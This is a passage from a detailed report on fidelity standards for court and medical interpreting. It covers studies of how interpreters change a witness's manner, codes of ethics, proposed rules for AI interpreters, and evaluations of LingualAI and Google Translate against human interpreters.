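| Tag (Berk-Seligson's data) | "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" | Spanish for "Did you make a report about this incident?" | The challenge. The witness hears a neutral question. |
| Discourse marker (invented) | "Well, you didn't call the police." | Spanish for "You didn't call the police." | The signal that the lawyer doubts the last answer. |
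| Hesitation (invented) | Spanish for "It was, er, it was about nine, I think." | "It was about nine, I think." | The struggle to remember, which a juror might take for honesty or for evasion. |
| Register (invented) | Spanish for "The guy took off." | "The gentleman departed." | The witness's everyday way of speaking. |

A missing word can also make a witness seem uncooperative. When a lawyer in the Simpson trial put it to the witness Rosa Lopez that she had not made a flight reservation, she answered in Spanish, "No, but I am going to do it as soon as I leave here." The interpreter left out the "No", so in English she seemed to dodge a question she had answered directly. Lopez also said she was not going to phone at one in the morning. Mason and Stewart, who analysed her testimony, suggest that "I'm hardly going to phone" would have conveyed her irritation better. A reviewer who counts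 every extra word as an addition would penalise "hardly", even though it brings the rendition closer to what she meant.

Translating a verb can shift blame. Spanish speakers often say "Se me cayó el vaso", roughly "The glass fell on me", where an English speaker would say "I dropped the glass." The English is natural, but it makes the speaker responsible in a way the Spanish does not. Berk-Seligson found that interpreters could increase or reduce the blame expressed in testimony. Software can also shift blame. When Esposito ran interview transcripts through Google Translate, "it could have been me", from a speaker who meant they might have been the murder victim, became Italian for "I could have done it."

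### What mock jurors made of the changes

Recordings show how often interpreters change a speaker's manner, but not whether those changes influence listeners. To test this, Berk-Seligson played mock jurors different English versions of the same Spanish testimony and asked them to rate the witness.

In one experiment, the original testimony contained many hedges, which one interpreted version kept and the other left out. Listeners who heard the hedges judged the witness significantly more negatively. In another experiment, the versions differed in politeness markers such as "sir" and "ma'am". Listeners rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy in the polite version.

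Among mock jurors who spoke Spanish, however, hedges made no significant difference to ratings, and politeness improved only the ratings for competence and intelligence. Hale points out that these jurors could also understand the original testimony, so they may have ignored the interpreter, or rated the interpreter's competence rather than the witness's. The main results are therefore most relevant to jurors who depend on the interpreter, as most do.

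Berk-Seligson also tested active against passive verbs. Interpreters have a reason to preserve this distinction however it affects jurors' opinion of the witness, because the court often has to decide who did something.

Politeness helped Berk-Seligson's witness, although O'Barr had listed excessive politeness as a feature of powerless speech. A witness may seem respectful if she uses a few polite words but timid if she uses many. Politeness also varies by language. Spanish speakers say "señor" more than English speakers say "sir", often just to get someone's attention, so an interpreter who translates it as "sir" every time may make the witness sound unusually deferential.

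Hale tested whole speaking styles instead of single features. She took testimony from four witnesses and prepared several versions:

- the original Spanish, for Spanish-speaking listeners
- the English that the court interpreter had actually produced
- a polished English version with no powerless features
- an accurate English version that copied the witness's hesitations, repetitions and other features as closely as possible.

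The polished version scored significantly higher than all the others for credibility, competence and intelligence. Three of the four court interpreters improved their witness's ratings, and the fourth, who added hesitations and bad grammar, lowered them. The accurate version received almost the same ratings as the original Spanish.

That last result suggests that faithful interpreting can give a jury much the same impression as the original speech. The evidence covers only four witnesses and one pair of languages, and the Spanish and English versions had different listeners, who may not have used the rating scales in the same way. Even so, evaluators could use the same method on an AI interpreter. If English-speaking listeners consistently rate witnesses higher through the system than Spanish-speaking listeners rate the originals, the system is probably tidying up their speech. Any system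 that removes fillers and false starts before it translates could do this.

An interpreter who changes the wording in a way that improves a witness's ratings has still made an error. If the change makes a dishonest witness sound sure of himself, it harms the other side.

### Does the interpreter's timing matter?

Berk-Seligson's experiments measured what people thought of a witness, not verdicts. She concludes that an interpreter could make the difference between a guilty and a not guilty verdict, but a jury can find a witness impressive and still convict. A later Australian experiment measured verdicts as well as impressions, though it varied the timing of the interpreting rather than its faithfulness.

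Hale, Martschuk and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, ran a simulated trial in front of 447 mock jurors. Some heard the accused give evidence without an interpreter, some through a consecutive interpreter, and some through a simultaneous interpreter. Jurors who heard the consecutive interpreter found the interpreting more distracting and, in the afternoon, remembered fewer facts. But they took a significantly more favourable view of the accused's evidence, and found the prosecution less convincing, than jurors in the other two groups. Verdicts did not differ between the three groups.

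The choice between two AI designs could therefore affect a witness's credibility even if both produce the same words. A chain of programs that waits for each speaker to finish works more like a consecutive interpreter, while a speech-to-speech model works more like a simultaneous one. The experiment used human interpreters, so it doesn't show how jurors would respond to a synthetic voice. A court should test a system with the timing and the loudspeakers or headphones that it intends to use.

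Research on whether consecutive or simultaneous interpreting is more accurate is limited and contradictory, according to *Interpreting in Interrogations and in Court* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2019). Consecutive interpreting did better in court, while simultaneous interpreting did better elsewhere. Accuracy fell in both modes when the questions were leading.

### Trained interpreters and untrained bilinguals in police interviews

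Many cases depend on what a suspect said to the police before the trial. Police interviewers often try to build rapport, for example by using a suspect's first name, saying "don't worry" or mentioning their own children. These remarks are meant to get the suspect to talk, but an interpreter may think they are safe to drop because they contain little evidence.

Goodman-Delahunty, Hale and Martschuk tested this with 100 people in Sydney who interpreted between English and Spanish. About 45% had formal training in interpreting and the rest were untrained bilinguals. Each interpreted a 25- to 30-minute suspect interview, with 60 questions and answers adapted from a real drug importation case. Professional actors who didn't know which participants were trained played the officer and the suspect. The script included legal terms, side conversations and other difficulties.

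Goodman-Delahunty reports that trained interpreters kept 85% of the verbal rapport markers, while untrained bilinguals kept 60%. The other differences were also large. She reports them as effect sizes, which measure the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and treats 0.83 as large.

| What the researchers compared | Advantage of trained interpreters, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Avoiding errors and omissions | 1.98 |
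| Keeping verbal rapport markers | 1.56 |
| Reproducing tone of voice | 1.54 |
| Reproducing pace | 1.48 |
| Reproducing vocal emotion | 1.18 |
| Reproducing facial expressions | 0.87 |

Some untrained bilinguals changed the officer's "I" to "we", which made them sound like part of the police team. Others changed "I would like to ask you" to "He would like to ask you", which put more distance between the officer and the suspect. In *Interactional management in a simulated police interview*, Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk (2020) add that untrained bilinguals did not interpret everything and did not say at the start that they would interpret everything. Trained interpreters were rated higher for trustworthiness, confidence, likeability and knowledge.

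As in the clinical studies, nobody assigned people to training at random. The suspect's answers were scripted. The experiment therefore shows that trained interpreters preserved more of the officer's attempts to build rapport, but it doesn't show that a real suspect would have said more as a result.

Half of the participants received a short guide to rapport before they began. The guide helped the untrained bilinguals keep more rapport markers but made no difference to the trained interpreters. The equivalent for an AI interpreter would be a written instruction to preserve these markers, which is possible only if the system accepts instructions.

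The team's marking scheme is a useful model because accurate content earns only 30 of the 100 marks. Style and verbal rapport are worth 15 each, and interpreting protocol, legal language, management of the conversation and general command of the two languages are worth 10 each. A system that scored nine out of ten for content, four each for style and rapport, and seven for each of the other categories would get 90% on a test of content alone but 67% under the full scheme. A court might reasonably choose other weights, but it should not let a high mark for content hide a low one for style.

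### Why most interpreter errors do not overturn a verdict

Appeal courts often let a verdict stand despite serious interpreting errors, because they usually overturn it only if an error made the trial unfair or could have changed the result.

Criminal Defense of Immigrants' *Duty to Object*, part of a guide for US defence lawyers, cites *People v. Koch* (1993), in which an Illinois appeal court said that minor inconsistencies caused by linguistic misunderstandings did not justify reversing a conviction. It also cites *State v. Mora* (1993), in which Rhode Island's highest court held that interpreter errors had not made the defendant's trial fundamentally unfair. *Interpreter Errors*, also from Criminal Defense of Immigrants, describes a Georgia death penalty case, *Rodriguez v. State* (1999), in which the court rejected a complaint about inaccurate interpreting because other witnesses had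 given the same evidence.

The reasoning in the Georgia case works better for errors about facts than for errors in manner. If three witnesses say that the car was red, an error in one witness's answer about its colour may not matter. But if an interpreter makes a defendant sound evasive, other witnesses cannot correct that impression by confirming the facts.

Appealing over an interpreting error is also difficult in practice. The lawyer generally needs to have objected at the trial, but one who doesn't speak the witness's language may not notice the error. The official transcript often contains only the English, and changes of tone or hesitation are especially hard to prove from a written record.

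A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence of good interpreting. A court could use an AI interpreter for years without a reversal even if the system made every hesitant witness sound confident.

### A checklist for a court-grade test

Court codes commonly require interpreters to preserve everything, but a test needs a definition of "everything". Bilingual reviewers should work from audio, because a transcript omits tone and pace. For both the lawyer's questions and the witness's answers, they should record whether the rendition kept, weakened, strengthened or lost each feature in the table. They should report these results separately from the score for facts.

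| Feature | What reviewers should check | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Question form | A leading question is still as leading, and an open one is still open. | Demanding a tag when another phrase has the same force. |
| Built-in assumptions | "What did she say?" has not become "Did she say anything?" | Giving full marks because the topic is the same. |
| Discourse markers | The rendition keeps the challenge or control in "well", "now" and "you see". | Expecting one fixed translation for each word. |
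| Repetition | A repeated question is asked again. | Treating the repeat as wasted time. |
| Hedges and hesitations | The witness sounds as sure or unsure as in the original. | Penalising only the hesitations that the interpreter adds, and not those removed. |
| Politeness | The speaker is as polite as in the original, by the standards of each language. | Matching every "señor" with a "sir". |
| Register and swearing | Slang is still slang, and an angry outburst is still angry. | Rewarding cleaner or more educated speech. |
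| Responsibility | The rendition assigns no more and no less blame than the original. | Accepting a natural-sounding verb that names a culprit the witness did not name. |
| Grammatical person | "I" is still "I", and has not become "he" or "we". | Ignoring the change because everyone knows who is speaking. |
| Rapport | Reassurances, names and acknowledgements are still there. | Dismissing them as small talk. |
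| Voice | Pace, tone and emotion match the speaker's. | Scoring from the transcript alone. |

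## Choosing a standard of fidelity

Reviewers need to agree on what a correct rendition is before they can count errors. A rendition can pass under one standard and fail under another, especially when a speaker swears, dodges the question or uses an idiom.

Suppose a lawyer asks a witness whether her brother decided to take the money. The witness answers in Spanish, "¿Y a mí qué carajo me pregunta? Yo ahí ni pincho ni corto." She is annoyed, swears, uses an idiom for having no say in something, and avoids the question. An interpreter could aim at any of four standards.

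| Standard | Rendition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | "And to me what prick do you ask? I there neither stab nor cut." | Jurors hear nonsense, followed by what sounds like a denial about a knife. |
| Same meaning | "Why are you asking me? I have no say in that." | Her claim survives, but her anger doesn't. |
| Same pragmatic force | "Why the hell are you asking me? I don't get a say in any of that." | Jurors hear the claim, the irritation and the informal style. |
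| Same effect on the listener | "Come on, why ask me? I don't get a say in any of that." | The interpreter has guessed that English-speaking jurors would judge the swearing more harshly than Spanish speakers would. |

The last three renditions all leave the lawyer's question unanswered, as the witness did. An interpreter who said "I don't know" would fail under every standard, because the witness never claimed not to know.

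The fourth standard is hard to apply, even though giving jurors the impression they would have had if they spoke Spanish sounds the fairest. The interpreter has to predict how strangers will react, and the twelve jurors may each react differently. An interpreter could also use this standard to justify almost any tidying up. A bilingual reviewer can listen to a recording and judge whether "hell" is about as strong as "carajo", but can't check a guess about what jurors would have thought. Keeping the force of the testimony may also produce much of the same effect. In Hale's experiment, English versions that copied the witnesses' style received almost the same ratings as the original Spanish.

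### What the professional codes require

Professional codes come closest to the third standard. The *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) defines an accurate rendition as one that preserves the content and intent of the original. Interpreters may not soften or strengthen what people say, and they must convey obvious lies as the speaker told them. In court and in psychometric assessments (standardised psychological tests), they must also keep hesitations and incoherence.

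US court rules are similar. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Canon 1. Accuracy and Completeness* rejects word-for-word interpreting where it would distort the meaning, but requires interpreters to render every statement, however obscene or rambling. The federal standards in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* require interpreters to preserve the speaker's level of language and add no explanation. A manual from U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary, also bars interpreters from converting currencies or units of measurement. If a speaker makes a mistake, the interpreter must reproduce it and let the others in the courtroom deal with it.

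In US healthcare, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) is revising its code of ethics. Under its *National Standards of Practice* (2005), the purpose of accuracy is to let people know precisely what each speaker has said. Interpreters copy the speaker's register and tone, and they don't replace medical terms with simpler explanations. In the draft revision, *Accuracy And Completeness* gives a broader purpose, "to make possible communication" between a patient and a provider who don't share a language or culture. *Introduction to the Revised Code* encourages interpreters to consider the context and the likely outcome of a decision instead of following strict rules. NCIHC has collected comments on the draft but has not finalized the text, according to its *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*.

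The draft moves only part of the way towards the fourth standard. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* still tells interpreters not to add, omit or substitute anything, and to pass on small talk and rude remarks. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Issue | NCIHC | U.S. Courts, the Florida court and Minnesota | AUSIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Everything, including side comments | Everything, including misstatements; no summaries | Everything, including obvious lies |
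| Register and tone | Same formality, politeness and emotion | Same level of language; emotional emphasis without acting it out | Same emotion and force |
| First person | Whenever possible and effective | Yes | Yes |
| Impartiality | No personal opinions; withdraw if unable to stay objective | No conduct that could look biased | No opinions, even if someone asks for one |
| Advocacy | Only to prevent serious, imminent harm | No advice, opinions or services other than interpreting and translating | None |

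The sharpest disagreement is over advocacy. NCIHC's draft lets an interpreter speak up for someone during a consultation if there is objective and verifiable evidence of serious, imminent and avoidable harm, and if the person who could prevent it already knows and has done nothing. AUSIT does not allow interpreters to advocate at all.

All three allow interpreters to speak for themselves if they do so openly. An Australian interpreter who asks for a repetition must tell everyone what is happening. A Minnesota court interpreter who needs to explain a term must first ask the court's permission. A healthcare interpreter might begin, "This is the interpreter speaking."

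### The case for the conduit model

Under the conduit model, an interpreter passes on everything said, adds nothing and otherwise stays out of the exchange. One advantage is that if the interpreter adds nothing, the speaker is accountable for the words.

In US criminal cases, prosecutors can use a defendant's own statements as evidence against him. When a suspect speaks through an interpreter, the court has to decide whose statement the English version is. Ito (2016) argues in *Who Is the Declarant of the English Translation* that the English version should count as the suspect's own only if the police video-record the interview and a certified court interpreter verifies the translation.

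Ito tried this on a Toronto police interview of 1,283 utterances, conducted through a Dari interpreter. With the help of another Dari interpreter, Ito spent 22 hours checking the recording and concluded that the police interpreter had acted as a conduit 95.1% of the time. In 32 utterances, the interpreter was effectively the author of the words. The officer and the suspect could have noticed some clues without knowing both languages, such as exchanges that nobody interpreted. But Ito found that only a complete check translation could establish accuracy. A court therefore shouldn't assume that an interpreter, human or AI, acted as a conduit just because the rules require it.

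The model also puts people on an equal footing. *Dealing with legal terminology in court interpreting* quotes Hale's definition of the court interpreter's job as putting a person who doesn't speak English in a position as similar as possible to that of someone who does. Nobody tidies up a rambling answer from an English-speaking witness, so a Spanish-speaking witness shouldn't have that advantage either.

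Finally, the conduit model prohibits hidden editing. The same chapter gives an example from a Spanish criminal court. The judge said the defendant and another accused person would together have to pay €200 in civil liability, then told the interpreter to ask whether the defendant admitted the facts and accepted the penalties. The interpreter asked, "So, you accept the charges?" The defendant couldn't give an informed answer because he hadn't heard about the €200. Researchers who studied 55 criminal proceedings in Spain found an average of 21 errors an hour that could have affected the outcome. U.S. Courts bars summary interpreting because summarizing lets the interpreter decide which parts of a statement matter.

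### The case against it

Researchers who studied interpreters at work found that they often shaped the conversation. The Swedish linguist Cecilia Wadensjö argued that interpreters both relay what people say and coordinate the talk, for example by stopping a long speech or choosing whom to interpret when two people speak at once. Claudia Angelelli, who observed interpreters at a hospital in California, found that they took a visible part in consultations, for instance by explaining technical terms. Brad Davidson, who also studied hospital interpreters in California, described them as gatekeepers who helped keep appointments on schedule, partly by controlling which of the patient's remarks reached the doctor.

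Elaine Hsieh studied how interpreters and healthcare providers work together. *When Distress Goes Unseen* (2026) summarises her findings that both may try to manage the content and course of a consultation, and that communication therefore depends on how well they coordinate.

Some doctors welcome this. In *Physician perceptions of the types of roles interpreters play*, doctors who treat children described interpreters as managers of the conversation, relationship builders and cultural insiders as well as conduits. One appreciated it when an interpreter took him aside after a visit to give him more information. But the family couldn't correct what the interpreter told him in private.

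*Interpreting in healthcare*, a review of ethical issues, found that 101 publications discussed the conduit role, 58 discussed the cultural broker (who explains one culture to another), and 53 discussed the patient advocate. Most raised the concern that an interpreter can't be a conduit and also perform the other two roles.

Evidence that interpreters shape conversations doesn't establish that they should. Davidson's findings could even support stricter rules, because a patient suffers if her complaint never reaches the doctor. Wadensjö's point is harder to answer, since somebody has to coordinate an interpreted conversation. Even an AI interpreter that never speaks for itself does some coordinating, because its settings determine how long a pause must last before it starts talking and which of two overlapping voices it follows.

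Critics also object that two people can hear accurate renditions and still misunderstand each other. Loyola University New Orleans' *Competence*, a guide for lawyers, cites scholars who want interpreters to give up verbatim renditions and make sure that the speakers understand each other. But if an interpreter does this silently, neither speaker can tell that the interpreter is deciding what each of them needs to hear.

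The codes offer a way to resolve much of this dispute. The interpreter can follow the conduit model when she renders what others say, and deal with misunderstandings openly, speaking for herself.

### Do helpful alterations justify a licence to alter?

Two clinical studies graded significant alterations as harmful or helpful. The first, by Pham and colleagues (2008), covers ten family conferences in intensive care. According to *How Effective Is Communication in the ICU*, 70 relatives took part at two hospitals, with trained interpreters. Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008) reports that the interpreters altered more than half of the statements, sometimes softening harsh ones. The researchers judged 93% of the potentially significant alterations likely to harm communication and 7% likely to help it.

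The second study, by Jackson and colleagues, covers routine primary care. According to its abstract, 4% of alterations had a negative effect on the visit and 1% had a positive effect.

Harmful alterations therefore outnumbered helpful ones by about thirteen to one in intensive care and four to one in routine visits. These ratios don't settle whether interpreters should be allowed to alter what people say, because many of the harmful alterations were presumably slips, and permission would cover only deliberate changes. To find out how often intended improvements go wrong, researchers would have to grade only the changes that interpreters made deliberately.

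A better argument is that interpreters can usually get the same benefit openly. Suppose a doctor says "biopsy" and the interpreter suspects the patient doesn't know the word. She could silently replace it with an explanation, which a reviewer might grade as helpful. Or she could tell them both that the term may need explaining. The doctor would then explain it herself and learn that this patient needs plainer language. If the interpreter was wrong about the patient, the mistake would waste only a few seconds.

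Silent changes are faster and sometimes kinder. A family may be grateful to an interpreter who softens a blunt sentence. But the interpreter has to decide in the moment, while the researchers judged the effects afterwards, knowing the whole conversation.

The case for letting an interpreter silently alter what people say is even weaker for AI. A human interpreter who softens bad news affects the families she works with, but a model with the same habit could affect every hospital that uses it, and the doctors and patients would have no way to notice. In 2025, NCIHC's *Public Comment on the Critical Importance of Language Access in Healthcare* also argued that AI tools could not match human interpreters' ethical judgement. NCIHC promotes the use of qualified interpreters, and AI has improved since then, but a rule against silent alteration doesn't depend on this claim.

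### Proposed rules for an AI interpreter

An AI interpreter's rendition should aim for the same pragmatic force as the original. Developers can decide how the system should handle a departure from the speaker's words by imagining a listener who understands both languages. If that listener would say the rendition changes neither what the speaker said nor how she said it, the system can make the departure without announcing it. If the languages or the conversation require the system to intervene, it should tell everyone that it is doing so. It should never make choices that belong to the people talking, such as how blunt to be or what advice to give.

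| Departure | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changing word order or grammar | Moving a German verb from the end of the sentence | Silent |
| Replacing an idiom or swear word with one of equal force | "I don't get a say" for "ni pincho ni corto" | Silent |
| Choosing a detail that the speaker left open | "My cousin" must become male "primo" or female "prima" in Spanish | Announce, and ask if it matters |
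| Interrupting or asking for a repetition | A lorry passes during the answer | Announce |
| Explaining a word with no equivalent | The name of a local illness | Announce, and ask the speaker to explain |
| Missing part of what was said | Two relatives speak at once | Announce |
| Correcting its own earlier rendition | "Hives" should have been "insect bites" | Announce |
| Softening, strengthening or tidying | "She is dying" becomes "She is very ill" | Never |
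| Dropping a remark that seems rude or irrelevant | A joke about the weather | Never |
| Correcting a speaker or converting units | The doctor says 50 milligrams but seems to mean 5 | Never; render it as spoken |
| Answering, advising or giving an opinion | "Can I take ibuprofen instead?" | Never |

In the dosage example, a clinic could let the system translate "50 milligrams" and then say that the doctor said 5 earlier, leaving the correction to the doctor. A court interpreter would translate the figure without comment.

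An AI interpreter should make its announcements to everyone, in both languages, and make clear that it is speaking for itself. *Addressing the Needs of Migrant Workers in ICUs in Singapore* describes similar guidance for doctors who volunteered as interpreters. They had to introduce their own observations with words such as "As the interpreter, I am sensing that". The AI should also use a different voice for announcements, so that nobody mistakes them for the patient's words.

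Under these rules, developers who use a translation-only model have to add a way to make announcements, and those who use a general voice assistant have to keep it from answering questions. Both have to decide how much doubt justifies an interruption.

### How the rules vary by setting

Testimony needs the strictest standard of fidelity. The system should keep hesitations, contradictions and incomplete sentences, because the court may use them to judge the witness. It should address any announcement to the judge and ask for permission before explaining a term. It shouldn't volunteer remarks about the witness's culture, because that would amount to giving evidence.

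When a patient is deciding whether to consent to treatment, the greatest danger is that the system will omit or blur a risk. "One patient in a hundred has a stroke" must not become "Strokes are rare." The system also shouldn't confirm that the patient understood. AUSIT lets interpreters testify to the accuracy of their interpreting but not to whether anyone understood it. The doctor can instead ask the patient to explain the operation in her own words, and the system should interpret her explanation accurately, including any mistakes.

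The temptation to soften a message is strongest when the news is bad, and doctors themselves may use vague phrases. In one of NCIHC's scenarios, a doctor tells a family that the patient will receive "comfort measures only". This could mean stopping curative treatment, arranging a hospice or concentrating on pain relief, so the interpreter asks the doctor what she means. An AI interpreter should do the same, and it should convey the doctor's expressions of sympathy as carefully as the medical facts. Minnesota's rule about conveying emotional emphasis without acting it out is also useful for synthetic voices, because the family can already hear a mother crying and it would be grotesque for a machine to imitate her sobs.

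In counselling and psychological assessment, how a person speaks may be part of what the clinician is assessing. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a study of interpreted dementia assessments, describes a clinician asking in Swedish, "Have you lost interest in your looks?", a question from an anxiety and depression questionnaire. The interpreter said in Arabic, "You no longer care about your looks," and the patient said no. The clinician heard an answer to a neutral question, but the patient was responding to a statement about himself. An AI interpreter should therefore keep the exact form of test questions, even if another form sounds friendlier.

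Counselling also requires patience with silence. NCIHC's draft tells interpreters to respect pauses and a speaker's natural rhythm. A system that treats two seconds of silence as the end of a turn could start talking just as a patient is about to say something difficult.

### Hard cases

Insults are simple to handle under these rules, though uncomfortable. If a surgeon is rude, the patient should hear the rudeness at the same strength. A product that filters out profanity or makes everyone sound courteous breaks the rule. If a patient mutters to her husband that the doctor is an idiot, the system should interpret that too. In fairness, everyone should be warned at the start that the system will interpret everything it picks up.

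NCIHC describes an interpreter who conveyed a surgeon's rudeness and then asked the patient whether he wanted her to request more politeness. He declined because he cared more about the surgeon's skill than his manners. The interpreter was right to ask before acting on the patient's behalf. An AI interpreter should not offer to intervene, since the patient has heard the surgeon's tone and can object through the system.

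Cultural misunderstandings are harder to handle. Suppose a doctor advises parents from a culture where babies usually sleep with their mothers to put their baby in a separate bed. They say "Yes, doctor" in a doubtful tone. The system should say "Yes, doctor" and, if it can, keep the doubtful tone. It shouldn't change the answer to "No" or tell the doctor that people from this culture say yes when they mean no. NCIHC warns that an interpreter's knowledge of a culture is only a hypothesis about how any one person lives.

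NCIHC suggests that interpreters consider asking the doctor to explain the reasons for such advice. An AI interpreter could say, "This is the interpreter. It may help to explain why you recommend this." The suggestion does little harm if the system is wrong, because parents who already agree only hear a reason. In court, the system would need the judge's permission to intervene.

A patient who seems not to follow presents a similar problem. She may answer a different question, fall silent or agree to everything. The system shouldn't simplify the doctor's words to help her, because the doctor would then overestimate how much she understands. In a dementia assessment, simplifying would also hide the difficulty the doctor is looking for. The system should interpret the odd answer faithfully and may announce that it doesn't seem to match the question. The doctor can then find out whether the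 cause is the interpreting, the medical language or the patient's condition. An audio-only system will miss a puzzled face, so the doctor must keep watching for one.

One of NCIHC's own cases shows the harm that strict openness could do. A video interpreter suspected that someone listening to an appointment by phone was abusing the patient. The interpreter used a pretext to get the clinician to move the screen out of the room, raised the suspicion in private and persuaded the clinician to check safely with the patient. The suspicion was correct, and the patient received information about how to leave.

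An AI interpreter would have alerted the abuser if it announced everything to everyone, and would have left the abuse undiscovered if it only interpreted. But a system allowed to hold secret conversations could pass false suspicions to clinicians without giving patients a chance to answer them. It is safer for hospitals to have clinicians routinely speak to patients alone, with nobody else on the line, and bring in a human interpreter when they suspect abuse.

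## Testing an AI interpreter against human interpreters

Once a hospital has chosen a standard of fidelity, it can give an AI interpreter and a human interpreter the same speech and grade both renditions. Two studies published in 2026 made this comparison with medical speech. In one, a system built for clinics preserved meaning almost as well as certified interpreters. In the other, Google Translate made seven times as many clinically significant errors as trained interpreters. The studies used different software, languages, speech and scoring, and any of these can change the outcome.

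### LingualAI and two certified interpreters

Singh and colleagues tested LingualAI on three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations in English and Spanish. Their system chains together speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech. The scripts had 18 lines for the clinician and 15 for the patient. Two pairs of native speakers recorded them, so that the result would not depend on one person's voice. LingualAI interpreted both recordings of every line, and two certified medical interpreters each interpreted the scripts.

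Nine bilingual clinicians rated the renditions on 12 qualities, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), without being told which were human. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which allowed LingualAI to score up to 0.30 points below the interpreters. Because a limited number of ratings gives only an estimate of the average gap, they calculated how large the gap could plausibly be, with 95% confidence, and required that upper limit to stay below 0.30.

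| Quality | Interpreters' lead, in points | Upper limit | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
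| Rhythm and intonation | 0.59 | 0.81 | No |
| Confidence in clinical use | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

A system can pass this kind of test and still be measurably worse than human interpreters. The interpreters did better on meaning by an ordinary significance test (p = 0.024), but the gap fell within the margin. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of margin. The researchers based theirs on earlier studies, a rule of thumb that half a standard deviation is the smallest difference that matters, and clinicians' view that a shift of 0.30 would begin to affect their confidence. When they applied a stricter margin of 0.20 to two of the three consultations, only terminology passed.

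The raters often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers wanted first impressions, so they did not train the raters to score alike. Participation also fell from eight raters for the first consultation to four for the third. Another likely cause is that the rating scale was too easy. For nine of the 12 qualities, at least three-quarters of all ratings were 5, which left little room to distinguish a good rendition from an excellent one.

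Some raters may have recognised LingualAI's synthetic voice. The researchers expect this would have lowered its scores, so the results would understate how well it conveyed meaning.

The test consisted of separate recorded lines, so nobody interrupted, mumbled or changed their mind halfway through an answer. It provides reasonable evidence that LingualAI can convey the content of clear, scripted Spanish and English about as well as two human interpreters, but little evidence of how the system would perform in a real consultation.

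### How a good average can hide a dangerous error

Suppose a system interprets 20 lines. Nineteen score 5, and one scores 1 because the doctor said "don't take these together" and the patient heard "take these together". The average is 4.8. A perfect interpreter would average 5.0, so the gap of 0.20 is within LingualAI's margin.

Adding lines to the test makes the average gap more precise but no better at detecting dangerous errors. With only 20 lines, the system would still fail, because the upper limit would be about 0.55. If a hospital tests 400 lines and 20 of them score 1, the average gap is still 0.20, but the upper limit falls to about 0.27 and the system passes despite 20 dangerous errors.

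LingualAI's results were averaged in a similar way. The analysis used 38 pairs of scores for each quality, which matches 19 sets of ratings (eight, seven and four raters for the three consultations) in two directions. Each score was therefore probably one clinician's average over five or six lines, and a single disastrous line would have lowered it by less than a point. The researchers reviewed comments and recordings and found that most of the remaining errors concerned delivery. That is reassuring, but a hospital would also need a count of errors grouped by how much harm they could cause.

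Machine translations can get high average ratings and still contain errors that affect test results. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions for testing AI models in nine languages, medical experts gave the machine-translated questions average scores above 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. But when the experts corrected the translations, the models' measured accuracy shifted by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. Anyone who writes a test script in English and has software translate it could introduce similar errors.

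### Google Translate's voice mode in six languages

For *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, researchers at Georgia State University took 14 passages from recordings of real outpatient visits. The doctors rambled, repeated themselves and said "um". The passages averaged 78.5 words, and the longest had 140.

A researcher read each passage into Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. The interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English then translated every version back into English, and two researchers compared the results with what the doctor had said. A clinician who did not know which language was used, or whether a person or the app had interpreted, judged which errors mattered clinically.

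The table gives the number of wrong passages out of 14 for each language.

| Language | App, linguistically wrong | App, clinically wrong | Interpreter, linguistically wrong | Interpreter, clinically wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 6 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Arabic | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Burmese | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Swahili | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
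| Total of 84 | 28 | 28 | 17 | 4 |

The app was clinically wrong in 33.3% of passages and the interpreters in 4.8%. The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% in the other four languages. In one serious error, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning."

#### Checking the published statistics

The paper's abstract reports stronger evidence than its results section. For clinical errors, the test statistic is 45.07 in the abstract and 24.00 in the results section. For linguistic errors, the figures are 19.78 and 7.12. The counts in the table show that the abstract is wrong.

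The researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at passages where the app and the interpreter differed. If *b* is the number that only the app got wrong and *c* is the number that only the interpreter got wrong, the statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

For clinical errors, *b* − *c* is 28 − 4 = 24, because passages that both got wrong cancel out. The sum *b* + *c* depends on how many passages both got wrong. If the app also failed on all four passages that the interpreters got wrong, the sum is 24 and the statistic is 24.0. If it failed on none of them, the sum is 32 and the statistic is 18.0. The results section's 24.00 is therefore possible, but 45.07 is not. Any value above 3.84 is conventionally significant, so the main finding still holds.

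The figures in the abstract of *There's not an APP for That* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) first appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The app got 56 passages clinically right, and using 56 in place of *b* gives (56 − 4)² / (56 + 4) = 45.07. The same mistake, combined with a common correction for small samples, gives 19.78 for linguistic errors. The researchers seem to have corrected the results section before publication but left the old numbers in the abstract.

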